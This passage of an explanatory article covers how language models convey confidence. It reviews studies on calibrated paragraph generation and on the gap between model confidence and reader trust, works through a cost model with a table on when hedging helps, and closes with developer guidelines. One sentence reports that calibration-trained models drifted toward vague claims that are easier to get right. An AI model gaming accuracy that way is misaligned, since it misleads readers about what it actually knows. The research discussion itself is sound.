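Readers of the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions, although the training had used only simulated readers. It also held for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Readers of this small model were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4, which had far more factual knowledge.

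The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the text. Outside the study, readers bring their own beliefs, and someone who is sure the war ended in August may discount a paragraph with a September date.

The model's confidence was still reasonably calibrated claim by claim when it wrote biographies, a task it had not trained on. But this can guarantee little about a single claim. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, the model expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so a reader who split the probability between those two countries would have assigned none to the correct one. The model used "certain" only for the vague claim that Byrne had a profound impact on the sport. Band and colleagues noticed that their models made more of these imprecise claims, which are easier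 to get right.

### What readers believe without such training

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured two gaps between models and readers of their ordinary answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. If readers were 85% confident in answers to which the model gave 70% confidence, the gap would be 15 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

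People generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers, who works at the university, described a disconnect between what models know and what people think the models know. He said that models could learn to give explanations that convey their uncertainty better.

Closing the calibration gap would not by itself make readers calibrated. In data from the study that Steyvers and Peters reproduce, GPT-3.5's confidence on multiple-choice questions was too high, so readers who matched it perfectly would also have been overconfident. That confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from errors (AUROC 0.778), and a reply without hedges would leave out this information.

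Steyvers and Peters argue in their review that readers depend heavily on hedges and may trust a reply more when it has none. People who don't know a subject are probably the easiest to mislead, because they have to judge an answer by surface features such as its length. The review also cites evidence that the human preferences used in post-training are biased against replies that express uncertainty. Training on those preferences would remove the cue that readers rely on most.

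People may like a hedge even if it doesn't help them. In 2026, Liu and colleagues asked people to compare RLMF's rewritten replies with those of an earlier training method. RLMF's wording won between 95% and 98% of the comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. The raters judged style and did not predict which answers were right, so the result can't show whether they trusted the model more when it was more accurate.

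### What a needless hedge costs

False certainty costs a reader who acts on a wrong date. A needless hedge costs the time spent checking a right one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, an error costs $L$ and a check costs $C$, then checking is worthwhile when:

$$(1-p)L > C$$

If an error would be 50 times as bad as the trouble of checking a claim, the reader should check any claim with less than 98% confidence. If it would be five times as bad, the cut-off is 80%.

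If a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are each 99.9% likely to be right and 100 are each 70% likely, about 31 will be wrong. The table compares four ways of hedging these answers, assuming that readers check every hedged answer and that checking always finds any error. Losses are in units of the effort of one check.

| What the model hedges | Checks | Errors that remain | Total cost if an error costs 50 | Total cost if an error costs 5 |
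|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30.9 | 1,545 | 155 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 answers at random | 100 | 27.8 | 1,491 | 239 |
| The 100 weak answers | 100 | 0.9 | 145 | 105 |

Hedging only the weak answers works far better than the alternatives when errors are serious, and still works best when they are minor. Hedging everything beats false certainty only when errors are serious, and the table overstates its benefit. Readers who see "probably" on every line will likely stop checking, and then the results in the first row apply to them. Random hedges are worse than none when errors are minor, so a model that can't distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones gains little from learning to hedge.

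Hedging a settled fact can also create false balance, a harm the table leaves out. It would also blur the contrast between hedged and plain sentences, which is the clearest signal of confidence in most models' current wording. A plain statement is therefore better for settled facts such as the date Japan signed the surrender.

Some readers need more than a plain statement. For a lawyer whose case depends on a date, an error might be 10,000 times worse than the trouble of checking, so even an answer given with 99.9% confidence is worth checking. No single rule for hedging suits both the lawyer and someone doing a quiz, which is one reason for a model to state its confidence as a number when a reader asks.

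Developers have begun to write down how their models should express confidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning, and for conveying neither more nor less confidence than the model has, which covers both accurate and faithful wording. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec roughly rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. They encourage hedging when the doubt should change what the user does, which is close to the rule for checking above. The ranking places a needlessly hedged right answer below a confident one, but it doesn't settle how many needless hedges are worth accepting to avoid one confident error.
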